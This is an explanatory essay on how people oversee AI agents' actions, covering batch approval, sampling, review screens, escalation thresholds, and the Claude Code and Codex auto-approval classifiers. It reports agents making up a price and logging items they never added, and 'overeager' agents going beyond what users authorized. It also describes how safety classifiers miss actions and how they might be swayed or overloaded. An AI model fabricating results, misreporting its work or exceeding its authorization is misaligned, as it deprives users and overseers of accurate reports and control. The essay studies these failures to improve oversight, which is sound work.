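Suppose the billing agent has renamed a variable in 40 files, and a program confirms that each edit only replaces the old name with the new one. The programmer can judge the new name once for all 40 edits, and reading every edit would add very little. But approving the name would give no reason to accept an edit that also changed how the software calculates tax, so batch approval depends on the evidence that the edits are alike.

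The best-known dispute over batch approval involves the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the company's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system, which compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna's rules did not cover. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to the report, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

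Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for checking billing codes on common, low-cost procedures, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster. Cigna also said that the check did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. But a patient may still have to pay for a treatment if the insurer refuses the claim.

The average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't show whether the review was adequate, because a doctor who spent a minute on a batch of 50 would have the same average. If the denials applied a sound rule about codes, and each claim plainly fell under it, a minute might be enough to confirm that the system had sorted the batch correctly, because the careful medical work would have gone into the rule. But if each denial was a judgment that a particular patient did not need the treatment, the doctor would have to look at that patient's record,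 since two patients with the same codes could deserve different answers.

Patients who sued Cigna in federal court in California argue that their insurance plans promised them a doctor's judgment. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a case, so the judge did not decide what the doctors had done.

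The mass signing of American foreclosure papers is a clearer case of signatures without review. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take a house from a borrower who has stopped paying. Lenders often proved the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swore to have personal knowledge of the facts. In 2010 it emerged that employees at several large companies had been signing these documents in bulk. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month, which left him at most about a minute for each, and that he did not have the personal knowledge he had sworn to.

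Several lenders suspended foreclosures that autumn. In 2012 the five largest companies that collected mortgage payments agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over these signatures and other abuses.

The employee's oath was false even though many of the borrowers had missed their payments and the amounts on many affidavits may have been right. He swore to knowledge he did not have, and the court relied on his oath in place of a witness it could question. A company could instead have told the judge how its computer system calculated the debts and how often its staff had checked the results, and let the judge decide whether that was enough.

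When a person approves an AI agent's actions on a screen, the signature can imply more review than took place. For example, a program might check 50 payments against their invoices, and J. Smith might approve the batch after seeing only the total. If the company records "reviewed by J. Smith" beside each payment, the record overstates what Smith knew. The company could accurately record that the program checked every payment and that Smith approved the batch after seeing the total.

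The design of the batch also affects how readily a person objects. If a reviewer can stop one doubtful payment only by rejecting all 50, acting on a faint suspicion delays 49 good payments. A false alarm therefore causes more disruption, which pushes the reviewer towards approval. A reviewer who can remove the doubtful payment and approve the others has much less reason to ignore the doubt.

### Samples

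Reading a sample lets a person examine some actions closely instead of glancing at all of them. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues already do this informally, by spot-checking important files or skimming the names of new functions. Their choices may be shrewd, but a random sample would let them calculate how likely they are to find a problem, which these informal checks don't.

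Let N be the number of actions, K the number of harmful ones among them, and n the number that a person reviews. Each harmful action has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. If the sample is a small part of the whole, the chance that it contains at least one harmful action is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer reads a random sample of 300. Each harmful action has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all ten are left out is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. So the reviewer has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

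The reviewer also has to recognize it. If they recognize a share r of the harmful actions they see, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − rn/N)ᴷ

For a reviewer who recognizes half the targets, the chance of finding at least one falls to 14%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it is 4%. A person reading a sample may do better than someone answering prompts, because no action is on hold until they answer, but they have the same difficulty spotting rare targets.

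Reading 300 actions at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten harmful actions, the reviewer would have to read about 2,600 actions, which would take nearly 22 hours. If only one of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it.

A clean sample therefore gives less reassurance than it may seem to. Suppose the reviewer finds nothing wrong in n actions. The *rule of three* estimates the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with this result. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

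(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer finds no harmful actions in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a set of 10,000 actions would contain about 100 harmful ones. This limit assumes that the reviewer recognizes every harmful action in the sample. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to 2%, or about 200 actions.

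Samples are much better at measuring common faults than rare ones. If the agent installs an unnecessary library in 8% of its actions, a sample of 300 will contain about 24 examples. The reviewer could then estimate the true rate at between 5% and 11%, which is accurate enough to show that the agent needs better instructions. If ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, a sample of 300 will contain 0.3 of them on average, so it will most likely contain none.

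A company can improve its chances by reviewing more of the actions that could do serious damage. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions delete data, send it outside the company, install software or spend money. The reviewer reads 250 of these and 50 of the other 9,500, so the total is still 300. The result depends on how many of the ten harmful actions belong to the high-risk group:

| Harmful actions in the high-risk group | Chance of finding at least one | If the reviewer recognizes half |
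|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 2 of 10 | 76% | 45% |
| 0 of 10 | 5% | 3% |

Even a rough classification helps a great deal. If it puts only two of the ten harmful actions in the high-risk group, the weighted sample has a 76% chance of including at least one harmful action, compared with 26% for a simple random sample of the same size. But if it puts none of them there, the weighted sample does worse than the simple one, because it includes so few actions from outside that group. The 50 ordinary actions in the sample provide a little protection against that mistake.

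Estimating a total from a weighted sample also requires weighting each group's results separately. Suppose the reviewer finds four harmful actions, all in the high-risk group. The reviewer read half of that group, so each harmful action found there stands for about two, and the better estimate of the total is eight. Applying the sample's overall rate of four in 300, or 1.3%, to the whole set would give 133. A harmful action found among the ordinary actions would stand for 190.

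Sampling usually happens after the actions have taken effect, so finding a harmful action does not undo it or identify any others. The main value of finding one may be that it prompts a wider search. A company that can delay its payments could hold a batch until someone has checked a sample, and release it only if the sample contains no problems. The agent must not be able to predict which payments the reviewer will choose, since it could then handle those correctly and neglect the rest.

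The company also has to decide whether to sample single actions or whole sessions. A reviewer needs the whole session to detect harm that comes from a combination of steps, but the same amount of reading then covers fewer sessions. Suppose the 10,000 actions come from 50 sessions of 200 actions each, and one session contains all ten harmful actions. A reviewer who reads one session at random has a 2% chance of picking it. A reviewer who reads 200 single actions at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, but may not be able to tell from a single action that anything is wrong.

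## What the reviewer's screen should show

A session of 200 actions is too long for most reviewers to read closely, so someone has to choose what the screen shows. The programmer in the billing example could see every command, the agent's explanation of each one, a summary of the session, or only the files that changed. Some of these displays come from a record of what happened, and others repeat what the agent wrote about it.

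In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% of developers said they review the changes an agent has made and 67% said they check its trace or logs. But 42% sometimes stop reading the agent's reasoning early or skip it because they are tired, pressed for time or faced with too much of it. 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

### Three studies of one agent's trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

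The first used the agent's ordinary display, which has a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate, and only three of those six participants noticed. Many people looked mainly at the final answer and went back to the trace only if something seemed wrong, and an estimated price looks much like a real one. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a restaurant order when the cart held only two.

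The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of these differences.

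In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

The results use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the usual spread of scores:

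g = J × (M₂ − M₁)/s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages for the old and new displays, s is the standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Ordinary display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
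| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because so few people took part. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may have saved no time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. These two rows also cover only some of the judgments, and the errors people found with one display may have been easier than those they found with the other. Over all tasks, the average time fell by only 12 seconds, from 233 to 221.

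The new display improved accuracy slightly, but it did not help participants catch more errors. They saw 24 wrong answers with each display, and the published averages imply that they found 13 with either one. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected when they used the ordinary display. With the new display, the people who missed errors were also more confident.

The ticks may be partly to blame, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. They prepared the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so the screen showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. Ticks from an independent check might have worked better, but the study didn't test any.

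### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This is a natural way to judge a colleague's work, and it does catch some failures, as when participants noticed that the agent had left out a step they would have taken.

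But a sensible process is good evidence only if failed attempts tend to look less sensible than successful ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that the answer is right, after looking = odds before × P(looks reasonable, if right)/P(looks reasonable, if wrong)

If half of the answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the right cases and 90% of the wrong ones, seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to about 51%. In the Magentic-UI tasks, many errors lay in the details of a step. For example, the agent opened the correct recipe page but didn't scroll down to the section it needed. A summary would describe that step the same way whether or not the agent had scrolled. As agents get better at planning, fewer of their failures will begin with a strange plan, so a sensible plan will be even weaker evidence that the answer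 is right.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. But when they used the specification, the summary that showed the least of the process, they went back to the original trace more often than with the other summaries, and some felt lost. A screen therefore probably needs a short overview that links each claim to its evidence.

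### Where a check breaks down

Evidence on the screen helps only if the reviewer looks for the right thing and understands it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what 36 people did when a coding agent gave them finished code. Each person had six short programming tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

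Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. The researchers traced how far each check got:

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
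| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly.

Very few people skipped checking. The biggest loss came from checks that were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not have. In five cases, participants had evidence of an error in front of them but didn't realize what it meant.

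A button that runs more tests would therefore do little by itself, because people also need to know what to test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools explain what a passed test establishes and point out requirements that no test covers. In the billing example, the screen might read "All 40 tests passed. None of them includes a refund." The researchers have not tested such a display. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so it may help less skilled reviewers most. However, those figures come from only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

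People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. This doesn't show that making everyone wait would help, because the longer average includes time spent making the repair.

The study also measured how often participants fixed a silent defect after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent completed one task correctly in between. This may mean that a failure makes people alert and a single success is enough to relax them again. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

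The result is thin support for planting failures to keep reviewers alert. Overall, participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment is fragile because it is based on so few cases.

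### Watching the agent and missing the page

A person who watches an agent live has to follow both the agent and whatever it is working on. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 22 people dealt with websites that used "dark patterns", designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing eight others. Participants could pause a recording, let it run to show approval, or skip the rest to object.

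People avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when they watched the agent than when they worked alone, four equally often, and two less often. The paper counts 14 improvements, but this includes the four ties. With pre-selected settings, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%, though each of these percentages comes from only about 11 people. The improvements may also be partly due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it had resisted manipulation better than five other agents.

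Participants often escaped a trick without recognizing it because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They noticed fewer tricks when overseeing the agent, reporting no awareness of manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of those they did themselves. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunneling, in which people look only where the agent is working. One participant said of the products on a page, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

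The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and the browser on the other. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one guessed that it had picked the cheapest product. One participant wanted the agent to present its top three options and let the user choose. This might show a reviewer more of what the page offers, but an agent that had been tricked could list the wrong three.

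### Showing effects instead of commands

Of the possible improvements to these displays discussed here, researchers have tried only effect previews and lists of assumptions on people judging an agent's work. Cognitive forcing comes from research on AI advice, and the case for making rejection as easy as acceptance comes largely from a dispute over immigration software. The case for warnings about irreversible steps rests mostly on what users say they want.

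A preview of effects emphasizes what will happen rather than the command itself. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues with the supplier invoices and the auditor included the most direct test of this. One group saw the agent's history as a chronological list. Another saw the same facts, with the relevant ones combined into a statement above the buttons saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The statement didn't call this a violation, but the screen also showed the user's instruction to send only totals, so the reviewer could compare the two.

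Reviewers with the statement approved 24% of unsafe requests, compared with 33% for those with the list, and decided about five seconds faster. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement may therefore have had no effect, and how the facts were arranged made less difference than whether reviewers were given them. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

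Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in normal work. The statements were also correct. In practice they would come from a monitor that records the agent's calls, not its explanations, and even that monitor missed some violations. Hossain and colleagues want a further study in which some statements are deliberately wrong, to see whether people notice. The green ticks in the Magentic-UI study suggest that many people wouldn't notice.

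The software can find out what a command like "python3 setup.py" does by running it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a tool called Caper that does this for each command, reports what changed, and undoes the changes if the approver objects. In tests against six other systems on two benchmarks, Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes. But its approver was a language model, so the tests don't show whether a person would read or understand the reports.

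A sandbox also can't show what will happen after an email or payment reaches someone outside, so the preview can only be the message or payment order itself. Even that seems to matter to users. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, nearly all were unhappy with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it first. Their reaction is a good reason to show drafts, but it doesn't show how many bad emails they would have stopped. Previews also slow the agent down, and it may have to simulate one step before it can preview another that depends on the result.

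### Listing requirements and assumptions

In the aquarium task, the agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment. A list of assumptions would let anyone in the family see and correct this one. It would also help where there is no single right answer. For example, the participants who noticed that ticket prices varied by day disagreed about which price to use.

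The billing agent's list might include "The temporary folder contains no original data". The programmer could check this in a minute, but might never have thought to ask about it without the list.

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked the lists of assumptions, and a few used them to find errors. But the researchers had written the lists by hand, and the last study tested them together with the ticks, links and highlights, so nobody knows how much the lists contributed. A reviewer also can't dispute an assumption that the list leaves out. And a list can persuade people to accept a result, just as a sensible process can. One participant accepted a result because the steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

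The evidence supports showing assumptions as open questions and reserving ticks for requirements that a separate program has verified. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also used a yellow question mark for requirements whose status was unknown. This distinction is useful because an agent's failure to find evidence of a problem doesn't show that there is no problem.

### Asking for a judgment first

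Cognitive forcing techniques make people think about a problem instead of just accepting a machine's answer. One is to have them record their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several of these techniques on about 200 people. According to the magazine Communications of the ACM, they recruited the participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

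People who used these techniques accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations than people who received the recommendations with explanations, but the designs that led to better decisions were less popular. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought, so the techniques may help least with the reviewers who most need them. The main comparison pools several techniques, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a judgment first.

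Later work provides some support. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of the explanation for a suggested answer and left them to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions in experiments with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar.

These experiments involved advice on small problems that people could solve themselves, but a reviewer facing an approval prompt usually has no answer of their own to record before seeing the command. The closest equivalent would be to ask the programmer which files the repair ought to touch before showing the agent's changes. If the programmer lists two and the agent has changed nine, the other seven are worth checking. This question would suit a finished repair better than a stream of short prompts,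 though whether it would raise the catch rate is unknown.

### Effort to accept and effort to reject

A screen can also influence a decision by making one answer more work than the other. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next action in an immigration case for an official to accept or reject. According to the campaign group Privacy International, which obtained the training materials, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

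The effect of such a rule depends on how much trouble the explanation is. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a recommendation is wrong. To the official, accepting a wrong one costs L, rejecting a right one costs K, and writing an explanation costs e. Rejecting is then worthwhile only if

p > (K + e)/(K + L)

If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a recommendation each feel about as bad to an official as losing five minutes, the official should reject whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Requiring a three-minute explanation for each rejection raises that threshold from 50% to 80%. An official who fully considered the possible harm to the migrant would treat a mistake as far worse than losing five minutes, so the explanation would hardly change the threshold. The rule therefore most affects officials who are already working mechanically.

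Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, in August 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. According to Computer Weekly, the group claims that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. But the Home Office says, in a statement quoted by the ICO, that staff consider each recommendation, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that IPIC does not make automated decisions.

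Both accounts could be true, since officials can be free to reject a recommendation and still find it easier to accept it. The Home Office could settle the matter by varying the rule at random and comparing how many wrong recommendations officials accept. Neither side offers such evidence.

There is a good argument for asking reviewers to give reasons, because a rejection without one does little to help the organization correct the tool. The organization could ask for a short reason for both acceptances and rejections, although people who accept hundreds of recommendations would soon paste in the same sentence. It could also let reviewers reject with one click and explain later.

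Refusing an AI agent's action often takes effort after the click, because a programmer who denies a command may have to tell the agent what to do instead or watch it try the same thing in another form. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted a way to propose an alternative. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. "Don't delete this folder" and "don't delete anything" would then each take one click. Nobody has yet measured whether easier refusals lead people to stop more harmful actions.

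### Marking steps that can't be undone

In the same survey, 77% of developers said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should make it clearer whether an action is reversible. Participants in the dark-pattern study also wanted to make decisions with lasting consequences themselves, especially decisions about money. Magentic-UI already asks for approval before an action it can't reverse. This work shows that people want to know whether an action is reversible, but none of it tests whether a warning makes them better at spotting a harmful step.

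The software would also have to get the warning right, which it can't do from the name of a command alone. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup. A company can remove code from a public website, but not from the computers of people who have already copied it. A wrong "reversible" label could be worse than none, because it would encourage the reviewer to approve. If most prompts carry a red warning, people will probably learn to ignore it, as they do with other repeated warnings.

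A specific fact may be more useful than a colored label. Before the billing agent empties the temporary folder, the screen could show "Permanently deletes 14 files. No backup found for 3 of them", followed by the names of those three. The programmer would then have a reason to open them, and would find last month's invoices.

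## Choosing which actions reach a person

If only one of the billing agent's 400 commands reached the programmer, and it was the command to empty the temporary folder, the programmer could afford to spend ten minutes on it. *Escalation* means sending a person only those actions that a rule or an automated check has marked as needing judgment. A typical system works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the software holds it.
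2. Fixed rules, a model or both give the action a risk score. Rules can settle the obvious cases cheaply and leave the unclear ones to the model.
3. The software compares the score with two thresholds. It runs the action if the score is low, blocks it if the score is very high, and asks a person if the score falls in between.
4. The person allows or refuses the action, and the software records the answer.

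A company can use its reviewers' recorded answers to adjust its rules and thresholds. But if the reviewers approved actions without reading them, the company would be copying their mistakes.

### What a threshold costs

A low threshold for asking sends many harmless actions to a person, and a high one lets more harmful actions run. The expected cost combines both kinds of error:

cost = (harmful actions missed × cost of a miss) + (harmless actions escalated × cost of a false alarm)

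Suppose 1,000 actions include five harmful ones, and each false alarm costs one unit.

| Threshold | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions escalated | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 200 | 250 | 700 |
| High | 3 | 10 | 160 | 1,510 |

The low threshold catches two more harmful actions but produces 190 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing one harmful action is worse than 95 false alarms.

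This calculation assumes that the person stops every harmful action they see. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, h the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, L the cost of a miss and K the cost of an interruption. Asking the reviewer prevents an average loss of phL, so it is worthwhile when

p > K/(hL)

If L is 50 times K, a perfect reviewer should see any action with more than a 2% chance of being harmful. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about 15%. Late in their sessions the testers caught 5%, which would raise it to 40%. When reviewers are this unreliable, it may be better to block a doubtful action than to ask them about it.

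### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Escalation can lower h, because every request uses some of the reviewer's attention. Turan simulated this effect with the 125 coding-agent actions from the study of disagreement about risk. Rules and a language model had scored each action, and Turan had personally labeled 83 of them as forbidden or in need of approval, which the simulation counts as dangerous.

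Turan first calculated which threshold would give the lowest penalty if the reviewer never tired. The penalty was 1 for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through a forbidden one. The best policy was to escalate almost everything, because the scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly in these difficult cases that catching every dangerous one meant escalating nearly every safe one.

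Turan then assumed that the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far (ℓ):

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, r_min, at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability is 100% for the first 25 reviews, falls by two percentage points with each further review, and levels off at 20% after 65 reviews.

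| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions makes about 60 decisions at the lowest reliability. If the system escalates only 64% of the actions, the reviewer sees 80 and makes only about 15 decisions at that level. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but the reviewer catches enough of the other dangerous ones to compensate.

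Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the finding that escalating everything is worse follows from that assumption. The finding also depends on how well the scores identify dangerous actions. Even a tired reviewer in this model stops 20% of dangerous actions, while unreviewed actions always run. If the scores were no better than chance, every additional review would help, and escalating everything would be the best policy. Escalating less improves safety only if the actions left out are mostly harmless.

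The percentages don't apply to ordinary work either, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous. A real coding session would probably need a much lower escalation rate than 64%. Turan also acknowledges that the model leaves out the mistakes real reviewers make even when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did.

Limiting escalation may also help with security, since an attacker could try to overload reviewers on purpose.

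### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code is the most widely documented attempt to screen an agent's actions this way. It began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic announced on October 22 that most of its other Claude apps would make it the default for new sessions on those plans the following week. By November 12, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

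Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order for deciding whether an agent may act. The user's rules come first, with some exceptions, and can allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first. If no rule applies, the agent can generally read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the action.

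The classifier that Anthropic described in March works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before making the final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the contents because they might include hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

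When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. The user can also open a list of recent blocks and approve one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. So unless the user has written a rule that requires a prompt, an action usually reaches a person only after repeated blocks or when the agent asks.

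In the billing example, the agent could list the project folder and rewrite a function without any check. The command to empty the temporary folder would go to the classifier, whose default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. That should protect last month's invoices, unless the classifier treats the deletion as one the programmer has already agreed to.

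### How well the classifier works

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, and Anthropic reports that this rate did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers refused.

By these counts, the testers would have added little to the classifier's check. They caught six (5%) of the 116 commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If a person had also had to approve every command, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who see only a few selected commands might do better, but the study didn't test that.

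The study gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, but Anthropic's March post gives one based on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The post also reports misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
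|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. If five of every 1,000 actions were overeager, the first stage alone would block about 81 more harmless actions per 1,000 than the full classifier and catch about 0.5 more dangerous ones, or roughly 155 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Anthropic says the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm, so using the first stage alone could be worthwhile near a production database, though perhaps not for routine work. The rate of five in 1,000 is an assumption, and this stricter setting would look worse if dangerous actions were rarer.

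The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It called auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

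Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested it with simulated attacks. The main change was to give the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the attacks in the pilot fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier had evidently lacked the same kind of context that a person needs to judge a command like "git push".

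### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

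These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would be harmful, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The flagging rates could plausibly differ, because the safety systems might flag a session in which the agent attempted something dangerous and the classifier blocked it. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

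Users also chose their own modes at that time, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than the tester study, in which the classifier and the testers judged the same commands. To measure how auto mode affects harm, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and count harmful actions across all sessions.

### Codex Auto-review

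OpenAI released a similar feature, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without internet access. When an action would go beyond these limits, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

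At one action every five seconds, 10,000 actions take about 14 hours. Under manual approval, the user would have received about 52 requests an hour, which would take 26 minutes to answer at 30 seconds each. With Auto-review, the user received three questions in 14 hours and could easily have given each proper attention.

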